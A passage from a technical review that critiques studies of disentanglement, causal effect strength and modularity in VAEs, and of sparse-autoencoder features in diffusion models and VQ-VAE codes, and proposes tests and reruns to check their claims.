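A correlation of 0.94 would have been weak evidence even if it had been correct. Two unrelated, normally distributed measures with three data points have a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 22% of the time. For the 0.99 between CES and disentanglement, the probability is about 6.5%. Trying products of several measures makes a strong correlation by chance even more likely.

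It may also not be a paradox that a model ranks differently on modularity and disentanglement. The two properties can differ in a real network, and the correlation-based modularity formula can give a low score to perfect separation and a high score to noise. The different rankings need no special explanation until one knows which of these cases applies.

### Effect strength and disentanglement change sign

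The later edition tests the relation between CES and disentanglement on a larger scale and makes it a main finding, but with the sign reversed. It reports that better disentanglement comes with weaker effects, and attributes this trade-off to the KL penalty, which suppresses some latent dimensions and leaves the others to specialise.

| Study and dataset | Models | Correlation between CES and disentanglement |
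|---|---|---|
| First edition | 3 | +0.99 |
| Later edition, dSprites | 5 | −0.95 |
| Later edition, 3DShapes | 5 | −0.92 |
| Later edition, CelebA | 5 | +0.17 |
| Later edition, SmallNORB | 5 | +0.49 |
| 2026 follow-up, dSprites | 5 | −0.04 |

These correlations come from the printed averages. For 3DShapes, the later edition reports −0.977, which matches the averages only if DIP-VAE-II is left out, but the correlation is strong with or without it.

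The trade-off appears on two of the four datasets with usable DCI scores. The claim in the later edition's conclusion that it held in every dataset contradicts the paper's results for CelebA and SmallNORB.

On dSprites, the result also depends heavily on the β-VAE, which had by far the lowest CES and the highest disentanglement. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42. The β sweep gives clearer evidence about the mechanism. As β rose from 1 to 16, CES fell from 8.115 to 3.067 and disentanglement rose unsteadily, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two measures over the five settings. In FactorVAE, raising the total-correlation penalty eightfold changed neither measure noticeably. The trade-off is therefore best seen as an effect of β on dSprites, and perhaps on 3DShapes, rather than a general law about VAEs.

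The 2026 follow-up by Roy and colleagues did not reproduce the trade-off on dSprites. The β-VAE scored lower on disentanglement than the ordinary VAE (0.114 against 0.199), reversing the earlier order. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up used fully connected encoders, a calibrated version of CES and a disentanglement score based on groups of pixels. If disentanglement is measured by the mutual information gap instead, the β-VAE ranks first again and the correlation with CES is −0.78. So for the same models, whether there is a trade-off depends on the disentanglement measure.

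### Modularity at both extremes

The modularity results changed even more between editions. The β-VAE's latent layer had a modularity of 0.438 in the first edition. In the later edition, it was 0.001 on dSprites, 0.220 on 3DShapes and 0.352 on CelebA. The follow-up, which uses an entropy-based formula, reports 0.087 on dSprites. Early layers scored 1.000 in the first edition and close to zero in the later one.

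Under the correlation-based formula, a score of 1.000 means that the activation changes caused by different factors are uncorrelated to three decimal places, which is suspiciously exact. Random noise has small correlations by chance, and a layer would need about 2.5 million independent units for random noise to produce a score of 1.000. Separate circuits would not normally produce this score either, because their responses are negatively correlated.

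A more ordinary cause would be that nothing was measured in a layer. If a list of activation changes contains only zeros, its correlation with any other list is undefined. Software often replaces undefined values with 0, and a correlation of 0 produces a modularity of 1. The first edition's early layers may have scored 1 for this reason, though only the code could confirm it.

A change in how the software averaged the responses could explain part of the fall to nearly zero in the later edition. Averages of signed changes would be mostly noise, which scores high. With absolute changes, the most active channels would dominate the response to every factor, which scores low. Neither edition would then provide much evidence about circuits in the early layers.

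The two editions used different sets of models, so some difference is natural, and chance also matters. On dSprites, the ordinary VAE had a latent modularity of 0.036 with seed 0 but averaged 0.132 over all three seeds, so the other two averaged about 0.18. Chance doesn't explain the β-VAE well, though, because its modularity on dSprites stayed at or below 0.002 for every β from 2 to 16.

Such low values could also come from faulty interventions. If the software paired pictures that differed in several factors, all factors would seem to produce the same response, and modularity would be close to zero however well the latent code separated them. The results on MPI3D and SmallNORB, where no model exceeded 0.034, would also fit this explanation. Printing the labels of a hundred pairs would show whether they differed in more than one factor.

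### Which findings hold up

The most consistent finding across the three papers is that the β-VAE had a lower CES than the ordinary VAE. This was true in the first edition, on all five datasets in the later edition, and on all five in the follow-up. It is also the least surprising result, because the β-VAE has a larger KL penalty, and it is not evidence about whether the units were monosemantic.

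By contrast, FactorVAE had the highest CES in the first edition but scored below the ordinary VAE on every dataset in the later one. The later edition's larger experiment therefore contradicted the claim that FactorVAE combines the strongest effects with the best disentanglement.

The improvement in disentanglement from β-VAE looks real on dSprites and 3DShapes, but the evidence is less precise than the later edition suggests. Its "95% confidence intervals" are mostly the average plus or minus one standard deviation. For the β-VAE on dSprites, the printed interval runs from 0.176 to 0.434, but a proper 95% interval from three seeds runs from about −0.09 to 0.70. The printed averages and ranges imply that all three β-VAE runs on dSprites scored higher than all three ordinary VAE runs. That is encouraging, but three runs per model are too few to give a useful estimate of the difference.

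The later edition also includes direct evidence of control on 3DShapes. Different dimensions of a β-VAE changed object colour, wall colour, floor colour, scale and orientation when each was swept alone from −3 to 3. Together with the model's disentanglement score of 0.805, this is good reason to expect some nearly monosemantic dimensions. However, the changes were judged by eye, and small side effects are easy to miss in a row of pictures.

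The later edition also claims that β-VAE helps when a dataset has few factors compared with the number of latent dimensions, and hurts when it has many. SmallNORB is a counterexample. It has five factors, as dSprites does, but the β-VAE scored 0.045 lower than the ordinary VAE. The later edition attributes this to the small amount of data and the fine detail of the factors. That may be right, but then the number of factors doesn't determine whether β-VAE helps. The supposed mechanism is also doubtful on dSprites, where the text says that β-VAE shuts down three to five dimensions but the paper's own count shows all ten as active.

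The finding that no architecture performs best in every case is more reliable, although the summary of winners wrongly lists FactorVAE as the best model on MPI3D. FactorVAE had a mutual information gap of 0.079, while three other models scored between 0.085 and 0.105.

Finally, the later edition presents an ablation study as evidence that each of its interventions is necessary. For instance, CES drops to zero when the interventions on latent dimensions are removed. But CES is defined by those interventions, so without them there is nothing to compute. The study shows which measurement each score requires, but it doesn't test whether the score accurately describes the network.

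### A rerun that would settle the rest

The main open question is how many latent dimensions are monosemantic, and answering it would take little compute. Training all 90 models took about 18 hours on one GPU, or 12 minutes per model. At that rate, training ten seeds each of the ordinary VAE and the β-VAE on both dSprites and 3DShapes would take about eight hours.

Before training anything, one would test the scoring software on made-up response matrices. A matrix in which each dimension responds to a different factor should give 100% monosemantic units, and one with equal entries should give 0%. This test takes a few minutes and would have revealed both the reversed formula and the scores of 1.000.

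The rerun itself would then have four parts:

1. Build pairs of pictures and confirm from the labels that only one factor differs in each pair.
2. Record the absolute change in every latent mean, remove passive dimensions, and compute an entropy score for each of the rest.
3. Edit each dimension, estimate all factors in the decoded pictures with a separately trained network, and compute the same score for the effects.
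4. Repeat both calculations after random rotations of the code, which gives the null baseline.

If the later edition is right that measuring effects makes every unit monosemantic, the scores in the third part will be near their maximum even for the ordinary VAE on dSprites. If the scores of 1.000 instead came from repeating one CES value, most of that model's dimensions should be mixed, as its low disentanglement suggests.

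The same pairs of pictures would show whether the latent modularity of 0.001 was an error. Even with a corrected modularity score, a claim that the early layers contain separate circuits would need the freezing test with matched random channels. That test could begin with the three shape channels that Roy named in the first edition, if the original model still exists.

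## Applying the tests to diffusion models and discrete codes

A VAE trained on dSprites has ten latent dimensions and five labelled factors, so its response matrix has 50 entries. A text-to-image diffusion model has thousands of channels, and nobody can list every property its images might have. The same tests still work, but researchers have to choose which concepts to test and report the denoising steps, image regions and prompts for which a unit responds to them.

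### Units that depend on step, position and prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models usually have three parts, as *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a denoising network uses those vectors to refine a compressed image, and a decoder converts the result into a full-size image. A unit can belong to any of these parts. Recent studies mostly examine SAE features in the denoising network, where each feature has a separate activation at every image position and every denoising step.

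Averaging over steps can make a selective unit look mixed. Suppose a channel responds only to layout at the first step and only to texture at the last, with equal strength. If these are the only two factors, its entropy score is 1 at each step but 0 when its responses are averaged over both steps. Averaging over positions has the same effect on a channel that responds to clouds at the top of the image and foam at the bottom.

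Without a renderer, the obvious way to change one factor is to edit the prompt and keep the starting noise. But replacing "a red car" with "a blue car" may also change the car's model or the street behind it, so one has to check each pair of pictures for other differences before entering the response in a matrix.

### The VAE inside a latent diffusion model

A latent diffusion model contains a VAE, but its code describes the picture position by position instead of summarizing the whole scene in ten numbers. The VAE in Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses a 512 × 512 picture into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers in all. Its KL penalty is very light because the VAE is meant to reproduce the picture accurately, while the denoising network learns which pictures are likely.

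Each position corresponds roughly to a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. If a wall fills 40% of the picture, its colour affects about 1,640 positions, so no single number in the code can control it. One of the four channels could still follow a local property, such as redness, at every position. Each set of four numbers summarises 192 pixel values, and small patches differ mostly in brightness and colour, so the channels are most likely to encode those. To test this, one could encode pairs of rendered scenes that differ in one factor and average the change in each channel over the affected positions. Whatever the result, properties such as object size would still be spread over the grid, which is one reason to look for them in the denoising network.

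### Features in a large image transformer

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that can generate an image in a single step. The SAE they examined most closely reconstructed the activations at layer 18, about halfway through the network. It had 64,000 features, of which 64 could be active at each position.

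At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, and fewer than 1,000 ever became active. This happened because a few dozen directions contained most of the variance in the layer's activations, so an SAE could reconstruct the activations fairly well by concentrating on those directions. Shabalin and colleagues then whitened the activations, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance, and the share of dead features fell below 30%.

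Whitening also changes how much each direction counts in the SAE's reconstruction loss. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 100 others have a variance of 1 each. Reconstructing the first direction alone explains half of the total variance before whitening and about 1% afterwards. The list of features therefore depends partly on how the researchers scaled the data.

Shabalin and colleagues labeled the features using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that accepts images and text. They gave it the pictures that activated a feature most strongly, with the active areas painted blue, and had it describe what the pictures shared. They then used it to check whether individual pictures matched the description. SAE features generally scored higher than the network's own neurons, but several neurons had exceptionally high scores and responded to connected areas with a fixed meaning. As with any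 test based on the strongest activations, a unit could score well and still respond moderately to unrelated things.

The scores also did not reflect a difference visible by eye. Shabalin and colleagues tested a second method, ITDA, which uses recorded activations as its directions instead of learning them. Its features scored about as well as the SAE's, but they mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's represented objects such as hats and faces.

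The evidence for control consists of examples rather than success rates. Adding a feature's direction to part of the image often produced the expected change, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. A feature for anime style affected images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". Subtracting a direction could remove only small details, and required much more complex prompts. Adding directions at every step caused visible artefacts, so in the published examples Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven steps. The SAEs were trained on single-step generations, which start from pure noise, so most of those five steps differed from the training conditions.

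### Locating a feature in time

Earlier work dealt with denoising time in different ways. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a separate SAE at each of several steps, which makes it hard to tell whether features at different steps are the same. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) trained one SAE on the whole sequence of steps.

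Yeung and colleagues recorded the output of one attention layer in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation. The layer has 1,280 channels at each position of an 8 × 8 grid, so 50,000 pictures gave 3.2 million sequences of six activations. A linear model can predict about two thirds of the variance at each later point from the previous one. They therefore kept the first activation in full and, for the other five, only the part the linear model did not predict. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the result, with about 50 active per sequence.

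Suppose grass first appears in the activations at the third point and stays there. In the raw sequence, a feature for grass has to cover the last four points. In the new version it can cover the third point alone, because the linear model predicts the rest.

Most of the new SAE's features became local in time. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the effect occurred at a single transition between points, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw sequences. But this comparison measures change relative to the same linear model that shaped the training data. When Yeung and colleagues subtracted neighbouring points instead, the figures were 59% and 37%, so much of the gap depends on the measure.

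Their second test does not have this problem. They took 290 pairs of prompts, switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known points, and tried to tell from the SAE features when the switch had happened. A simple rule based on the five features that changed most was right in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the SAE trained on raw sequences, which is the rate expected by chance. When the second prompt was in place from the start, the rule attributed the change to the first transition in 260 of 290 pictures. The approach also worked on a diffusion transformer, where a classifier using five features located a change of class in 62% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance.

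A feature that acts at one step can still have several meanings. Yeung and colleagues concede that the meaning and causal role of their features remain open, and that the kind of edit cannot be identified from five features. Their SAE explained 47% of the variance in the raw activations, compared with 58% for the ordinary version, so even a perfect account of its features would leave more than half of the layer's variance unexplained.

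The unit has also become more complicated. Each feature has one direction for the whole grid at the first point, but a separate direction for each of the 64 positions at the five later points, because the linear model there differs between positions. A claim that such a feature controls grass would therefore be a claim about all 321 directions.

### The same features, removed and inserted

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tested whether one set of SAE features could both remove an object and insert it. The model was SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model, and the SAE features came from *One-Step is Enough* (2024). They describe the last block before the middle of the U-Net. For each of 20 kinds of object, the method works as follows:

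1. Generate pictures of all 20 objects and outline each object with a segmentation network.
2. Rank the features by how much larger a share of the total activation they have on the chosen object than on the others.
3. Keep the smallest number of top-ranked features, up to 64, that can separate the object from its background with 95% of the accuracy of all the features together.
4. Choose the strength of the edit with a separate classifier that reads the block's activations. For removal, it should still detect the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. For insertion, it should detect the object in at least 95% of the edited patches.

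Baker tested removal on 1,000 pictures, one for each combination of 20 objects and 50 styles, and had image classifiers identify the object and the style. For insertion, Baker added the features inside the outline of a different object, then divided the change in the classifier's score for the inserted object by the average change in its scores for the other 19 objects. The table compares the method with SAeUron, an earlier method that ranks features over the whole picture, and with CASL, which trains a mapping from concepts to features. "Search" means Baker chose the removal strength by generating and scoring pictures, then reused it for insertion with the sign reversed.

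| Method and strength | Target object gone | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.99 |
| ESSI, search | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 2.64 |
| SAeUron, automatic | 72.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 2.59 |
| SAeUron, search | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 2.48 |
| CASL in the middle block, search | 25.4% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 0.63 |

Removal worked well and had few side effects. The classifier recognised over 99% of the other objects after ESSI's edits, so its errors can explain very little of the 82.7%. The search slightly inflates the results because it used the same 50 styles as the final test. CASL's poor results may not be typical, since its designers developed it on a different model and tested it on faces.

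But these edits did more than switch features off, because they multiplied each feature's activation by its average and by a negative strength, which ranged from −1 to −30 in the search. At a strength of −10, a feature with an average of 0.5 and a current value of 2 would go to −10, far outside its normal range. The results therefore show that making these features negative suppresses the object. Testing whether the features are necessary would require setting them to zero, as in the experiments that switched off GAN channels, and comparing the result with doing the same to random sets of equally active features.

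Baker set the strength of the automatic edits so that the object would nearly vanish from the block's activations, yet about a third of the pictures still showed it. For some objects, the edit may have reached its maximum strength before removing enough of the object from the activations. Or, as Baker mentions, later blocks and the text prompt may restore the object. In that case, the object's representation in this block is only one of several ways it can get into the picture.

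The evidence for insertion is weaker. A ratio of 2.64 means that the intended score accounts for about 12% of the total change across the 20 scores, compared with 5% if all scores changed equally. Some side effects are unavoidable because the edit is made on top of another object. The ratio also uses absolute changes, so it would be high even if the score for the inserted object fell sharply. The share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the new object would be easier to interpret.

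The unit in this test is also a set of up to 64 features, so successfully removing horses does not mean that any single feature represents only horses.

### Features in the text encoder

Some studies change the model's pictures without examining the image network. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They kept the roughly 10% of features that responded to nouns, adjectives or adverbs in captions, and amplified each in turn while generating pictures. An image-and-text model compared four sample images with and without the change and supplied keywords such as "elderly" or "desert".

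To validate the labels, they measured how similar CLIP judged pictures and prompts to be, over 100 pairs of prompts and attributes:

| Picture | Prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original plus the attribute | 0.228 |

Steered pictures matched the prompt with the attribute added better than they matched the original prompt, and the difference was statistically significant. But the similarity between the original pictures and the longer prompt is missing, so the difference could come from the longer prompt itself. Steering also lowered the similarity to the original prompt by 0.048, four times the 0.012 gained by adding the attribute, so it apparently changed much in the pictures besides the attribute. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, steering was much harder and many features had no clear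 meaning.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) avoided the labelling problem by fixing the concepts in advance. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, gave each attribute its own block of ten numbers, and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the prompt vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from those blocks. Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, including some with combinations of attributes absent from the training prompts. They note that this may be an easy case, and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

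In both studies, the features describe how the model represents its prompt. A text encoder can keep "blond" separate from "horse" even if every channel in the image network responds to both. Shabalin and colleagues give a similar reason for training on the image network instead.

Other SAEs are outside the generator. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE with 32,000 features to DINOv2's representations of real and generated pictures. They found, for example, that the generators they studied produced too few bird feeders and too many palm trees. These findings are useful for understanding the output, but the features belong to DINOv2 and its SAE, so they can't show whether any unit in the generators is monosemantic.

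### From an interpretable feature to a monosemantic model

An SAE can't show whether a network's own neurons are monosemantic, because its training objective doesn't depend on which directions in activation space correspond to neurons. Rotating a layer's activations by a random orthogonal matrix would turn monosemantic neurons into mixed ones. But if we rotate the SAE's encoder and decoder to match, its feature activations and reconstruction error stay the same. Clear features are therefore evidence only that the layer contains interpretable directions.

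However, the pressure to use few features can divide concepts in ways that depend on the SAE. A small SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for terriers and poodles. Because of this feature splitting, the number of monosemantic features depends partly on how many features the SAE was set up to have.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has features for birds and for penguins. When an image shows a penguin, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by including the bird information in the penguin feature and leaving the bird feature off. The bird feature then responds only to birds, so it looks selective, but switching it off would not remove penguins.

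Even two SAEs of the same size may learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features appeared in both. SAEs that penalise the sum of activations were more stable than those that cap the number of active features, as the SAEs for FLUX and SDXL-Turbo do. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses. A claim about a particular feature in an image generator would be stronger if the feature reappeared under several seeds.

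The most serious doubt is whether automatic scores of the kind used to label SAE features can distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that they fail to do so for language models. Something similar could easily happen with image models, because a layer with random weights still gives similar activations to similar patches. An SAE could find a feature in that layer that responds to red patches, and a labelling model would correctly call it "red". Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may pick up simple characteristics such as colour, and leave the question to future work.

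One reply is that a random network may contain interpretable directions inherited from the structure of the images. In that case, the SAE correctly identifies those directions, but its features are weak evidence of what the network learned.

Another reply is that trained SAE features match natural categories far more often than random directions do. Olson and colleagues counted features in DINOv2 that responded to nearly all the classes in some natural category, such as whales, and to nothing outside it. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE features, compared with six among as many random directions. However, only about one SAE feature in 1,000 met the standard, and the control used random directions in a trained network rather than an SAE trained on a random network.

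Interventions provide the best reply. A denoising network with random weights produces no recognisable pictures, so it can't reproduce Baker's result that pushing against horse features removes horses. But successful steering does not show that the SAE found the model's own units, since El Harzli and colleagues steered pictures with directions for concepts they had chosen themselves. This distinction matters for a claim that the model is monosemantic, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to remove horses.

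### What a circuit in a diffusion model would require

None of the studies by Shabalin, Yeung, Baker and their colleagues traces how features in one layer produce features in the next. *SharedSAE* (2026) comes closer because it uses a single SAE for all the attention blocks of a U-Net and all denoising steps, so one can follow the same features through the network. It reports that style concepts are spread over many features, and that the representative feature changes from block to block. This sequence suggests where to look for a circuit, but two features can become active one after the other because both depend on the prompt. To test the connection, one would freeze the earlier feature and check whether the later one still appears.

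Work on language models provides a template for the remaining tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured how closely each circuit's output matched the full model's, whether the circuit could do the task alone, and whether the model failed without it. It also compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a random set of connections may contain no complete path from input to output.

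A denoising network predicts noise, so one could compare the circuit's prediction with the full network's at each step. But a small error at one step changes the input to the next. If each of 50 steps preserved 95% of an effect and the losses multiplied, only about 8% would remain at the end. Two tests are therefore useful. In the first, the circuit receives the full model's partly denoised picture at every step, which measures its faithfulness at each step separately. In the second, the circuit generates the whole picture by itself. A circuit for horses should do well on both tests, and disabling it should remove horses without affecting cows.

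### Why sweeping a discrete code gives strange scores

The VQ-VAE differs from both kinds of VAE discussed so far because its decoder receives only vectors from a learned table, the codebook. Roy and colleagues trained a version with 512 codebook entries. When they swept its code from −3 to 3 on dSprites, the average causal effect strength (CES) was 0.166, about 2% of the ordinary VAE's. They attribute this to the way the model replaces each swept vector with its nearest codebook entry, which absorbs small changes.

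For example, suppose the encoder produces the vector (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains only (1, 0) and (−8, 0). If we sweep the first number from −3 to 3, the nearest entry is always (1, 0), so the picture doesn't change and CES is zero. If the second entry is (−2, 0) instead, every value below −0.5 selects it, so about 42% of the sweep changes the picture. Because the result depends on how far apart the entries are, a study of this kind should report that distance.

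Roy and colleagues describe CES as nearly zero on every dataset, but their own averages vary much more:

| Dataset | VQ-VAE | Ordinary VAE | VQ-VAE as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.166 | 8.231 | 2% |
| CelebA | 2.274 | 15.863 | 14% |
| MPI3D | 1.678 | 4.718 | 36% |
| 3DShapes | 9.424 | 22.848 | 41% |
| SmallNORB | 1.819 | 3.399 | 54% |

On four of the five datasets, the sweeps evidently selected other entries fairly often. The exception was dSprites, where two thirds of the total effect came from one of the ten dimensions.

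The specificity score on dSprites was over 200,000, compared with about 0.19 for the other models. Roy and colleagues attribute this to changes in extremely small regions, but no plausible region is small enough to produce that score. Specificity is 1/(H + ε), where H is the entropy of the changes across pixels, so a score of 200,000 requires H + ε to be 0.000005. If two pixels change equally, H is ln 2 and specificity is only 1.44. Even if one pixel accounts for 99.9% of the change and another for the rest, specificity is about 126.

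The likely explanation is that many sweeps changed nothing. When every change is zero, dividing by a tiny positive number gives a list of zeros, and the software calculates the entropy of that list as zero. Specificity is then 1/ε, which is a million if ε is one millionth. If a fifth of the sweeps were like this and the rest had ordinary scores, the average would be about 200,000. If so, an intervention with no effect gets the highest possible score, and the exact score depends on a constant added to avoid dividing by zero. A simple fix is to leave out interventions with no measurable effect and report how many there were.

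### Swapping codebook entries

Roy and colleagues conclude that CES requires a continuous code, but the formula only compares two decoded pictures. It works equally well if the intervention replaces one codebook entry with another, which they suggest as future work. Such a test could go as follows:

1. Encode a picture and record which entry appears at each position of the grid.
2. Replace the entry at one position with another that also occurs there in real pictures.
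3. Decode both versions and estimate every factor in each.
4. Repeat for many pictures, and compare the effects of a given replacement with those of random replacements between equally distant entries.

If the code is an 8 × 8 grid, the size of the last convolutional layer in these encoders, each picture has 64 × 511 = 32,704 possible single swaps. A random sample of them would be enough to estimate the average effect. The VQ-VAE reached the lowest reconstruction loss of the six architectures on dSprites, so its decoder must depend on the code. Swaps should therefore change the pictures much more than a CES of 0.166 suggests. If they don't, the explanation based on absorbed changes is wrong.

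Swaps would also help test whether an entry is monosemantic. It could count as monosemantic if substituting it for other entries always had the same kind of effect, such as adding a curved edge, in any position and any picture. Factors such as a shape's horizontal position need a different test. If a shape covers a block of 3 × 3 grid cells, moving it one cell to the right changes at least six cells, so no single entry or grid position can control where the shape is. One would have to exchange groups of cells between two pictures, much as Besserve and colleagues exchanged groups of channels, and check that the shape moves without changing its size or outline.
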